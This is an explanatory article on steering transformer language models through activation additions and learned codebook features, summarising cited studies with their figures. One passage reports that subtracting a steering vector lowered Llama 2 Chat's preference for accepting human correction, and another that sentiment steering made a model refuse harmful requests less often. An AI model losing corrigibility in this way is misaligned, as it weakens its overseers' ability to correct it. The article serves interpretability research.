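# Steering transformer outputs through learned internal features: discrete codes and continuous directions

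## What it means to intervene inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text and computes the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next. To do this, it passes each piece of the text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for that piece. The vector at one layer and one position in the text is called an *activation*. *Steering* means changing the model's output by altering its activations while it runs, without changing the prompt.

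An activation consists of hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers, so it is not obvious which alteration produces which change in the text. One family of methods uses a training procedure to extract recurring units from a large number of activations, then alters those units to steer the model. Some of these *learned units* are discrete codes, which are either on or off. Others are directions in the space of activations, whose strength a user can increase or decrease.

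### The path of one token

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each a number. In an example from Braun (2026), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, "cat" becomes token 1777. An embedding matrix then maps this number to the vector that the model learned for the token during training. Some models also introduce information about the token's position at this point, while others do so inside the attention blocks.

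The embedding is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position to which every attention and MLP block adds its output. Let $h_i^{(\ell)}$ be the residual stream at token $i$ on entry to layer $\ell$. Leaving out normalisation steps, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write one layer as

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

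Attention is the only step at which positions exchange information. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual vectors by learned matrices to get a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token up to and including the current one. The dot product of the query and each key determines the weight of the corresponding value. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the residual stream. Later tokens are excluded, so at the word "bar" the model cannot yet distinguish between its meanings in "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", an example from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026).

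The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately. It expands the residual vector into a longer vector, whose entries are the block's neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and projects the result back to the original length. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary entry, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

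### Places to intervene

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing itself. Steering is practical because blocks only add to this stream, so a vector that someone adds at layer 10 is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless a block in between has written its negative. The vector also affects later tokens through attention.

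An intervention can change the embedding, the residual stream between two layers, the output of a single head or of an MLP block before it enters the stream, or individual neurons. The researcher must also choose which token positions to change. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) shows that the place matters a great deal. It describes experiments from 2022 on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which used gradient descent to find one vector that makes the frozen model write out a given sentence word for word. Adding the vector at layer 6, at the first time step only, gave an overlap with the target sentence of 99.80 (BLEU-4, where 100 is a perfect match). Adding it to the embeddings at every step gave 33.99, and adding it at the output head gave 6.72.

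The most effective layer for an intervention varies. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) found that a vector that makes GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) write about weddings had the strongest effect at layer 6. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat.

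### Steering, prompting and changes to the weights

Prompting changes the input but not the network's weights. Fine-tuning continues training and changes the weights, which affects how the model processes every later input. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters. It freezes the original weight matrices and, for each one it adapts, trains two small matrices whose product is added to the original. Weight editing changes selected weights, for example to replace one stored fact. Steering keeps the weights and the prompt the same and changes the activations while the model runs. The effect can outlast the intervention within a single answer, because later tokens depend on the altered activations and the words already generated, but a fresh run without the intervention gives the original behaviour.

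Steering can be equivalent to changing a model's weights. Adding the same vector at every position is arithmetically the same as giving a layer an extra bias term, and Turner and colleagues use the phrase "virtual bias terms". With steering, however, the user can change this term for each request, or even for each token.

Prompting is a close relative too. A prompt supplies extra tokens, whose keys and values later tokens pick up through attention, while steering changes the keys and values of tokens that are already there. Zhu and Zhu prove that, for one attention head with the rest of the context held fixed, steering one token can have exactly the effect of adding another. The idea is simple. Say the existing token has unnormalised attention weight $a_t$ and value $v_t$, and the prompt token would have had $a_p$ and $v_p$. The steered token must then carry the weight $a_t + a_p$ and the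 value

$$\frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}.$$

Moving its activation part of the way towards the prompt token's activation produces this value. Getting the weight right as well requires a direction that changes the token's match with the query without changing its value, and the theorem assumes that such a direction exists. The equivalence is exact only for a certain set of queries, and the bound on the error grows linearly with distance from that set. Zhu and Zhu do not claim an equivalence for a whole model.

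### The difference of means

The simplest way to find a steering vector is to take the mean activation on text that has a concept and subtract the mean activation on text that lacks it:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation at a fixed layer and token position, $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the two sets of texts, and $\alpha$ is the *steering strength*. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the concept.

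Activation addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, steers a model using a single pair of contrasting texts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed a new prompt. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

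A single pair is noisy, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment, so Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter, "A" or "B", one of which represents the behaviour being studied. Most of what the two texts share then cancels. During generation, they added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, this raised the average probability of the "corrigible" answer (the one that accepts correction by humans) from 0.57 to 0.83, while subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. A system prompt asking for corrigible behaviour gave 0.79 on its own and 0.93 when combined with the vector. The same method failed for sycophancy, where the average probability was 0.63 before steering and 0.60 after. These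 averages cover only 50 test questions per behaviour.

The method takes little compute. On Llama 2 7B Chat, computing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. But the method needs labelled examples for every concept, so someone must have thought of the concept beforehand. Codebooks (learned lists of vectors from which a layer's output must be assembled) and sparse autoencoders, or SAEs (wide one-layer networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few active features), yield thousands of units in one training run on unlabelled text. Someone still has to find out what each unit stands for and label it, but only after training.

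### Why single neurons are poor handles

Individual neurons would be simpler still to adjust, but they are usually poor targets for steering. In the residual stream, the coordinates are arbitrary. If you rotated the whole space and rotated all the matrices that interact with it to match, the model would behave identically. MLP neurons are better candidates because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but most are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that might respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Turning up such a neuron would push the text towards all of them.

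In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from a machine with 100 known states, then looked for the neuron that best identified each state. These neurons averaged 70.5% precision, compared with 97.1% for codes (entries in a learned codebook) at the same recall. Some codes identified particular combinations of state and digit. There are 686 such combinations, but each MLP layer had only 128 neurons.

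The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping vectors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a small network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite vectors, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

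Features arranged in a pentagon interfere with each other. Neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. If one feature is active with strength 1, the dot products with the other four vectors are about 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two on the far side. The ReLU removes the negative values. The positive ones remain as interference, which is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. The trade-off is much better in high-dimensional spaces. An $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ vectors at right angles, but the number of *almost* perpendicular vectors it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. The authors called it "very unclear" how far the behaviour of such toy networks carries over to real ones.

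If it does carry over, it directly affects steering, because moving an activation along one feature vector leaves its reading on another unchanged only when the two vectors are exactly perpendicular. Braun cites a case in which steering a language model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse harmful requests less often.

### Whether concepts are directions

Difference-of-means vectors and SAE features both rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. The strong version of the hypothesis is that all features a network uses are directions, and the weak version is that some are.

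*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis. For example, the days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral in three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. A circle makes additive steering difficult because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector means "a day later". However, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that circles like that of the months can emerge when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional and linear, so a circular layout alone does not refute the hypothesis.

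The weak version is hard to refute because any counterexample may fall outside the "some" features it covers. Lee and colleagues argue that the claim can be tested only for a given model, layer, feature and dataset. A small GPT trained on the board game Othello illustrates why the definition of the feature matters. Linear classifiers on its activations could tell black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but could tell the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The survey also separates two claims that people often confuse: that a feature is linearly readable from an activation, and that the model uses it to produce its output. A classifier can support only the first claim, so testing the second requires an intervention.

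A roughly correct direction may be enough for steering, but in practice it matters how often this is true. Braun tested difference-of-means vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences within individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated positive from negative examples well. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. The evidence is a correlation across datasets, but it fits the view that only some concepts are represented linearly.

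### Two questions for every method

*Controllability* is how reliably an intervention produces the intended change in the text and how finely a user can set the size of that change. A *side effect* is any other change the intervention causes.

A positive mean effect doesn't show that a steering vector is reliable. Such vectors often do nothing on some inputs and, as Braun notes, push others the wrong way. A continuous multiplier also doesn't guarantee a continuous change in the output. In the sentiment experiments that Subramani describes, the sentence "the desserts were very bland" did not change at strengths 0.5 and 1.0, but at 1.5 "bland" became "tasty". In the opposite direction, the strongest setting turned "the taste is excellent!" into "taste is bitter taste is bitter", which is more negative but ungrammatical.

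Turner and colleagues used a steering vector to reduce toxicity in OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model. The vector lowered the toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, but disfluency (how improbable another language model finds the text) rose from 8.9 to 13.8, and relevance to the prompt fell from 0.369 to 0.329. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, toxicity fell less, from 0.114 to 0.108, and disfluency rose less, from 6.3 to 6.7. Broad tests of knowledge can miss this sort of harm. Panickssery and colleagues found no significant loss on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, but larger multipliers visibly degraded the model's text, so they restricted the range of multipliers.

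The effects of steering also depend on how many tokens are steered. Across four models and five tasks, Zhu and Zhu found that steering a short span starting at the last prompt token, sometimes just that token, often kept much of the control gained by steering every generated token, and did less harm to general capabilities. A control score is therefore hard to interpret without the side effects measured at the same steering strength and over the same tokens.

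## How a transformer is given a discrete codebook

Vector quantization replaces a vector with the closest entry from a fixed list, called a codebook, so a short index can stand in for a long string of numbers. Tamkin and colleagues add this step to a pretrained transformer by inserting codebooks after its attention heads or MLP blocks, then continue training until the model works with the codebooks in place. They released the method in October 2023 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Their codes picked out the states of a 100-state machine far better than single neurons did.

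### From an activation to a sum of codes

Let $a$ be the vector that a head or block is about to pass on, and let the codebook hold $C$ codes $c_1, \dots, c_C$ of the same length as $a$. The codebook layer first computes the cosine similarity between $a$ and every code, which measures how well two vectors agree in direction and ignores how long they are. It then takes the set $S$ of the $k$ most similar codes and puts their sum in the place of $a$:

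$$\mathrm{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|}, \qquad a \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i.$$

The sum has no weights. A code is either in it at full length or absent.

Suppose the activation is $(3, 4)$, the codes are $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$, and $k = 2$. The activation has length 5 and each code has length 1, so the similarities are $3/5 = 0.6$, $(1.8 + 3.2)/5 = 1$ and $4/5 = 0.8$. The layer picks the last two codes and outputs $(0.6, 0.8) + (0, 1) = (0.6, 1.8)$, which has a length of about 1.9. The original magnitude is lost, since the activations $(0.3, 0.4)$ and $(30, 40)$ would have produced the same output. The direction also changes by about 18 degrees, even though one of the codes matched it perfectly, because the layer ranks the codes individually without comparing the sums of pairs.

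In the real models, layer normalisation rescales each activation before it reaches the codebook, which removes most differences in magnitude. Tamkin and colleagues found that this normalisation made training more accurate and stable.

Each attention head has its own codebook, which acts on the head's output before the matrix that projects it into the residual stream. Each MLP block has one codebook, which acts on the block's output just before it joins the stream. The residual stream stays continuous because a codebook restricts only what a head or block can add to it and leaves what is already there unchanged. Tamkin and colleagues chose this placement because deep networks are easier to train with an intact residual stream. Their largest model, a 410-million-parameter Pythia, has 24 layers of 16 heads, and therefore 384 attention codebooks. With 10,000 codes each, these codebooks contain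 3.84 million codes.

### Training through a hard choice

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathcal{C}(x),\, \mathrm{sg}(x)\big), \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

The first term is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which penalises the model for giving the actual next token a low probability. The second is the mean squared error between the codebook's input $x$ and its output $\mathcal{C}(x)$, which keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. Without it, the codes often grew until training became unstable, because they are selected by cosine similarity, which ignores length and so does not limit their growth.

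The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat $x$ as a constant when computing gradients. The second loss can then move the codes towards the activations, but not the reverse. Tamkin and colleagues found that the model lost capabilities without this restriction.

The selection step creates a further difficulty because gradient descent can't learn through it. A small change in the activation usually leaves the same $k$ codes selected, so the output doesn't change and the gradient is zero. Occasionally a different code enters the top $k$ and the output jumps. The usual workaround is the *straight-through estimator*, which makes the hard choice on the forward pass but computes gradients on the backward pass as if the choice had been smooth. With this method, only the codes that the layer chose receive a gradient, so a code it never chooses never changes.

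### How much information gets through

A codebook layer can only report which $k$ of its $C$ codes it chose, so the number of bits it can pass on for each token is

$$\Big\lceil \log_2 \binom{C}{k} \Big\rceil.$$

With 10,000 codes, this comes to 14 bits for $k = 1$, 91 bits for $k = 8$ and 804 bits for $k = 100$. A 1024-dimensional vector holds 16,384 bits at 16 bits per number, and 4,096 even at 4 bits per number. But the codebook figures are for a single codebook, and an attention block with 16 heads and $k = 8$ can pass on $16 \times 91 = 1{,}456$ bits per token, about 9% of the 16-bit figure.

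The bottleneck is deliberate, since a small $k$ forces the network to use its few codes for whatever helps most with predicting the next token, but it can also make the model less accurate. In the state-machine experiments, Tamkin and colleagues had the models generate sequences and measured the percentage of transitions that the machine allows. The original four-layer model scored 96.8%, and adding codebooks with $k = 1$ to the attention heads alone lowered this only to 96.4%. With codebooks on the MLP blocks as well, the score fell to 63.7% at $k = 1$, compared with 91.5% at $k = 16$ and 95.8% at $k = 128$. Tamkin and colleagues studied the codes of the 63.7% model in detail, even though it was the least accurate of these models, because a model that uses one code at a time is the easiest to interpret.

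### The price in accuracy and speed

The losses are clearest on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Every model in this table had further training on that text.

| Model | Codebooks | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | none | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| Pythia 160M | none | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| Pythia 410M | attention, $k = 8$ | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| Pythia 410M | attention, $k = 64$ | 2.55 | 48.4% |
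| Pythia 410M | MLP, $k = 100$ | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| Pythia 410M | MLP, 16 groups, $k = 64$ each | 2.57 | 48.5% |

For steering, Tamkin and colleagues used the model with $k = 8$ attention codebooks, which is about as accurate as an ordinary model with well under half as many parameters. Raising $k$ to 64 recovers nearly half of the lost accuracy but leaves many more active codes to interpret.

MLP outputs are harder to quantize. Splitting each output vector into 16 equal pieces and giving each piece its own smaller codebook improved the results a lot. This technique is called *product quantization*.

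Codebooks reduced accuracy much less in a one-layer model of 21 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Attention codebooks with $k = 8$ reduced it from 59.3% to 57.9%, and MLP codebooks with $k = 100$ didn't reduce it. The two models differ in depth, size and training text, so comparing them doesn't show how the drop in accuracy grows with scale. Tamkin and colleagues tested no model with more than 410 million parameters.

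Codebooks also slow generation, because each one compares its input with 10,000 codes. On an A100 graphics processor, a 70-million-parameter model slowed from 57.5 to 27.9 tokens per second, and the 410-million-parameter model slowed from 14.8 to 4.6. FAISS, a library for fast similarity search, raised these speeds to 37.4 and 7.2. The slowdown ranged from 35% for the smaller model with FAISS to 69% for the larger one without it.

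### Why the network has to change as well

Tamkin and colleagues tried freezing the pretrained weights and training only the codebooks, once with the language-modelling loss and once with only the loss for copying activations. They also tried training the model and codebooks together from random weights. The table gives next-token accuracy for the two language models and the share of valid transitions for the state machine. All the codebooks here are on attention heads.

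| What the authors trained | TinyStories, 1 layer | State machine, 4 layers | WikiText-103, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network and codebooks | 57.9% | 96.4% | 46.2% |
| Network from random weights, and codebooks | 55.7% | 52.4% | 38.5% |
| Codebooks only, language-modelling loss | 47.1% | 58.5% | 31.2% |
| Codebooks only, copying loss | 51.7% | 43.4% | 28.4% |

(The 46.2% in the first row is the same setup as the 46.7% above. The paper gives slightly different figures in its two tables.)

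A likely reason is that a few codes can only approximate an activation, and the later layers of a frozen network learned to work with exact ones. Each approximation distorts the input to the next layer, which has its own codebook and adds its own error. If the network is trained too, the earlier layers can learn to produce activations close to useful codes, and the later layers can learn to read sums of codes. The experiments didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the last row, where codebooks that only copied activations lowered performance by 6 points in the one-layer model and 18 points in the 24-layer model. Some of the gap may come from tuning, since the settings for each variant were not searched exhaustively.

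Because adding a codebook requires retraining, the codes describe the fine-tuned network and only indirectly the original Pythia. Steering with them also requires running the fine-tuned network, which is slower and less accurate than the original.

### Dead codes and shared codes

After training, most codes in the state-machine model were *dead*, meaning they were never active on a test set of 10,240 sequences. The model had 20 codebooks (one for each of the four heads and the MLP block in each of four layers), with 10,000 codes each. The number of active codes ranged from 11 in the first MLP block, where the codes roughly correspond to the ten digits, to 3,071 in one of the third layer's heads. In total, about 13,900 of the 200,000 codes (7%) were active.

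Models that started with fewer codes ended up less accurate, so Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the dead codes play some role during optimisation. The surviving codes are used very unevenly. In a one-layer TinyStories model, a few codes were active extremely often and most were active very rarely, much like word frequencies in a language.

Some codes also stand for more than one thing. In the state-machine model, codes for particular states, or for a state and the digit after it, appear from the second MLP block onwards. At first most of these codes responded to only one state or combination, but in later layers several states more often activated the same code. States that shared a code had much more similar next-token predictions than randomly chosen pairs did. The authors guess that early layers identify the current state while later layers work out the prediction, at which point two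 states with the same likely successors no longer need separate codes. A label like "the code for state 40" is therefore safest in the earliest layers that have such codes. Other codes showed no pattern that the authors could recognise.

### Codebooks beside a frozen model

More recent designs avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the codebook out of the model's computation. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, run a language model as usual, record its activations, and train a separate network, CLVQ-VAE, on them. Its encoder slightly adjusts the activation from a lower layer, a quantizer replaces the result with a single code, and a small transformer uses the codes to predict the activations at a higher layer, for example from layer 28 to layer 32 of Llama 2 7B. The residual stream carries many features unchanged from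 one layer to the next, and spanning several layers is meant to give each such feature one code instead of a duplicate at every layer.

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, use a simpler version that rebuilds the activation of the same layer. In both designs, gradient descent trains the encoder and decoder but doesn't touch the codes. Each code $e_j$ instead follows a running average of the encoder outputs $z$ that the quantizer assigns to it. At each training step, with $Z_j$ the set of outputs in the batch assigned to code $j$,

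$$n_j \leftarrow \gamma n_j + (1-\gamma)\,|Z_j|, \qquad m_j \leftarrow \gamma m_j + (1-\gamma)\sum_{z \in Z_j} z, \qquad e_j \leftarrow \frac{m_j}{n_j}.$$

Yu and colleagues use this form. Both papers set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so each batch moves a code only slightly. Another loss pulls the encoder's outputs towards their codes. Tamkin and colleagues had to block this pull with a stop-gradient. The pull does no damage here because the encoder is an add-on and the language model's weights are frozen.

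Both designs also include measures against dead codes. During training, Garg and colleagues pick at random from the five nearest codes, favoring closer ones, so that codes other than the nearest still get some use. Yu and colleagues take any code that has gone unassigned for a set period and move it to an encoder output that the codebook represents badly.

The training takes little time and memory. Yu and colleagues' method took about 9 minutes and 2.5 GB of memory on 500,000 activations from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, took about 7 minutes and 17.5 GB. Hierarchical clustering, which compares every pair of activations, needed 229 GB for 200,000 activations and failed on larger sets.

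In both cases, the language model never runs on the codes, so it keeps its full accuracy and speed. This also makes a good codebook of this kind weaker evidence about how the model works. In CLVQ-VAE, the decoder also has access to the encoder's outputs from before quantization, so the codes don't have to carry all the information needed for the prediction.

To test whether a code matters, Garg and colleagues remove its direction from the activation that represents a whole sentence, then check whether a simple classifier can still predict the right label. On movie reviews, accuracy fell by 93% for RoBERTa, a model that encodes text but doesn't generate it, and by 13% for Llama 2 7B. Llama's accuracy fell by only 1.6% on news topics. RoBERTa's remaining accuracy on movie reviews was 5.9%. The task has two possible answers, so hiding the information would have left accuracy near 50%, the same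 as guessing. Removing the direction must instead have flipped most of the classifier's answers.

Yu and colleagues measured how much confidence in the predicted label drops after a similar removal. For Llama on toxic comments, the drop was 0.123 with their codes, 0.080 with hierarchical clustering and 0.050 with K-means. For RoBERTa on the same data, K-means did slightly better, with a drop of 0.483 against 0.466 for their codes.

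Both tests are about classification labels, so they don't show whether switching on one of these codes would change what a model writes. To find out, a user would have to write the code back into a frozen model's activations. If the code replaced the whole activation, the approximation errors from Tamkin and colleagues' frozen-network experiments would probably return.

### Models that learn to predict codes

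Another option is to build the codebook into pretraining, so the model never has to adapt to it afterwards. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song et al., 2026) does this with a model called ConceptLM. The model averages the activations of four consecutive tokens into one "concept" vector and splits it into segments, each with its own codebook of 64 entries. Extra transformer layers predict the next concept vector from the earlier ones, and the model adds the prediction to the activations of later tokens before it predicts words.

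Despite the name, the prediction isn't discrete. For each segment $s$, the model computes a weight $w_n^s$ for every codebook entry $e_n^s$ and outputs the weighted sum

$$\hat{c}^{\,s} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n^s\, e_n^s.$$

Hard assignment to the nearest entry is used only to train the codebook. The weights can vary continuously, so the bit limits on Tamkin and colleagues' codebooks don't apply here.

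A 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with this design averaged 45.1% on nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the ordinary version. When Liu and colleagues added it to an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and continued training, it made almost no difference (47.6% on four benchmarks, against 47.5% for continued training alone). Nearly all of the 64 codebook entries stayed in use, though this is much easier to achieve with 64 entries than with 10,000. Early versions sometimes collapsed to using only a few entries, which Liu and colleagues fixed by passing the codebook through a small two-layer network.

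*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), by the Intern-NCP Team at Shanghai AI Lab and LUMIA Lab, scales the idea up to 8.9 billion parameters and 5.73 trillion training tokens, with 32 codebooks of 128 entries each. The model reached the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, the open model on which it is based, after 51.3% of the tokens. Its average benchmark score was 2.45 points higher after the first stage of training and 0.59 points higher after the second. A codebook therefore no longer has to make a model worse at this scale, although part of the lead comes from the model's larger size. An ordinary model with the same number of parameters reached a slightly lower loss than the codebook model over the first 200 billion tokens, but it needed more computation.

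Neither paper reports an attempt to steer a model through its codes. In the closest experiment, which was fine-tuning rather than steering, the Intern-NCP Team retrained only the codebooks and the layers that predict them, a total of 17 million parameters, and froze the rest of the network. Training on mathematics problems in this way raised the average score on two mathematics benchmarks from 30.6% to 34.8% and slightly raised the average on five general benchmarks, so the codebooks do influence the output.

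Steering would mean overriding the weights during generation, for example by putting all the weight in a segment on one entry. In the 8.9-billion-parameter model, an entry covers only 128 of the 4,096 numbers in a concept vector, and one concept stands for a group of four tokens. The model also trained on mixtures of entries, so its response to a single entry is hard to predict.

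## Steering by switching codes on

Steering with a code means forcing it into a codebook layer's output. Tamkin and colleagues first look for codes that are active when a concept is present, then switch those codes on while the model generates text, regardless of which codes the layer would otherwise select.

### Finding the codes

To work out what a code represents, researchers collect passages where it was active and look for what they have in common. A code that is active around "candle", "matches" and "lighters" probably relates to fire. This is easier with codes than with neurons because a code is either on or off, while a neuron's weak activations can carry information that is missing from its strongest examples.

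In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, Tamkin and colleagues found a code for months that follow a preposition, one for names starting with "B" and one for years in the 2000s. The one-layer TinyStories model has codes for fighting, negative emotions and fire. A code isn't always active on the word that expresses its concept. The fighting code may be active on "the" but not on the adjacent word "quarrel", perhaps because the network can store information at a nearby token and retrieve it later through attention.

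To check such labels, they wrote text patterns for some of the simpler concepts and measured how precisely the codes picked out the matching tokens. On average, precision was over 30% higher for the codes than for the best neuron at the same recall. They acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours codes, because they only wrote patterns for codes they could already interpret. Many codes in the larger model "appear uninterpretable at a glance", which limits the concepts a user can steer towards.

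### Replacing one code or all of them

Tamkin and colleagues switch the chosen codes on at every token of the prompt and every token the model generates. The layer always adds up exactly $k$ codes, so a new code has to replace an active one. They tried replacing only the active code least similar to the head's original activation, and also replacing all $k$ active codes with $k$ copies of the target code.

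In the small example from the previous section, the activation is $(3, 4)$ and the active codes are $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$, which add up to $(0.6, 1.8)$. Suppose the target code is $(1, 0)$. The code $(0, 1)$ is the less similar of the two, so the first version replaces it and outputs $(0.6, 0.8) + (1, 0) = (1.6, 0.8)$. The second version outputs $(1, 0) + (1, 0) = (2, 0)$.

In general, with $c^*$ as the target code, $c_{\min}$ as the least similar active code and $S$ as the set of active codes, the two outputs are

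$$\sum_{i \in S} c_i - c_{\min} + c^* \qquad \text{and} \qquad k\,c^*.$$

The second expression does not depend on the text, so the head writes the same vector at every token. This is equivalent to deleting the head and adding a constant in its place. The target code also enters the sum $k$ times instead of once, so the push towards the concept grows at the same time as the head loses its normal function.

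The first version keeps most of the head's output, but it too removes a part, which varies from token to token. Additive steering differs because it adds the same vector everywhere and removes nothing.

### Swapping the states of a small machine

The clearest evidence that codes affect the output comes from the four-layer transformer that learned a 100-state machine. Each state has ten equally likely successors. The model reads each state as two digits, so the sequence 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. It has to predict the first digit of the next state, then the second.

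The last three MLP blocks contain two relevant families of codes. *State codes* fire on the second digit of a particular state. For example, code 2543 in the third block fires on the 0 of state 40. State codes identified states much more precisely than single neurons did. *State-plus-digit codes* fire on a particular digit when it follows a particular state.

To test whether these codes affect the output, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active code with the code for a different state and ran the rest of the network from there. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities $P$ with the probabilities $Q$ that belong to the other state, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

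$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The JSD is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. Tamkin and colleagues rescaled the JSD so that its value without a swap was 1, and averaged the results over 500 random state transitions.

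Swapping the state codes in the MLP blocks moved the predictions almost entirely to those of the new state. Swapping state-plus-digit codes made the predictions nearly identical to those of the new state and digit. The second test is more demanding because fewer continuations are legal. The 100 states have 686 state-digit combinations, so the ten successors of a state begin with about seven different digits on average. Once the first digit is fixed, usually only one or two second digits are legal, and a swap has to move most of the probability to the right one.

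Swapping the code in only one MLP block had a much smaller effect, and so did swapping the codes in all the attention heads. The model seems to store the state in several MLP blocks, so after a single swap the other blocks still contain the old state. A user who finds one code for a concept may therefore need to find its counterparts in other layers before steering works.

The model in this experiment has $k = 1$, so each swap replaces the whole output of an MLP block. That makes the result easy to interpret, but the codebooks damaged this model, which makes valid transitions only 63.7% of the time. The swap test concerns next-token predictions, and the codebooks lowered next-token accuracy much less, from 46.4% to 45.3%. But the test compares the model's predictions for one state with its predictions for another, so it doesn't establish that the model would go on to generate valid sequences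 from the new state. The more accurate models with codebooks on their MLP blocks use 16 or 128 codes at a time, so replacing one would leave most of a block's output unchanged.

### Steering the topic of a text

For natural language, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that control the topic. A topic lasts for many words, so they selected codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in at least one sequence. They then checked these by hand and kept the ones that were also often active in other texts on the same topic.

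They steered the 410-million-parameter model, with $k = 8$ codebooks on its attention heads, towards four topics. The table gives the share of generated texts that mention the topic.

| Topic | No steering | One code replaced | All codes replaced | Topic codes found | Heads containing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55% | 75% | 18 | 4 |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% | 18 | 8 |
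| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% | 12 | 5 |
| Songs | 20% | 32.5% | 85% | 17 | 11 |

The "one code" condition often replaced more than one code per head. If a head's codebook contained several codes for the topic, Tamkin and colleagues switched on all of them and removed the same number of the least similar codes. The 18 video-game codes are in four heads, so they took up an average of 4.5 of the eight places in each, compared with about 1.5 for songs. Video games had the largest increase in this condition and songs the smallest, so the gap between topics may partly reflect how much of each head the intervention overwrote.

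Replacing all the codes worked much better for every topic. It changes each affected head drastically, but only 4 to 11 of the model's 384 heads are affected, which is probably why the model could still write sentences.

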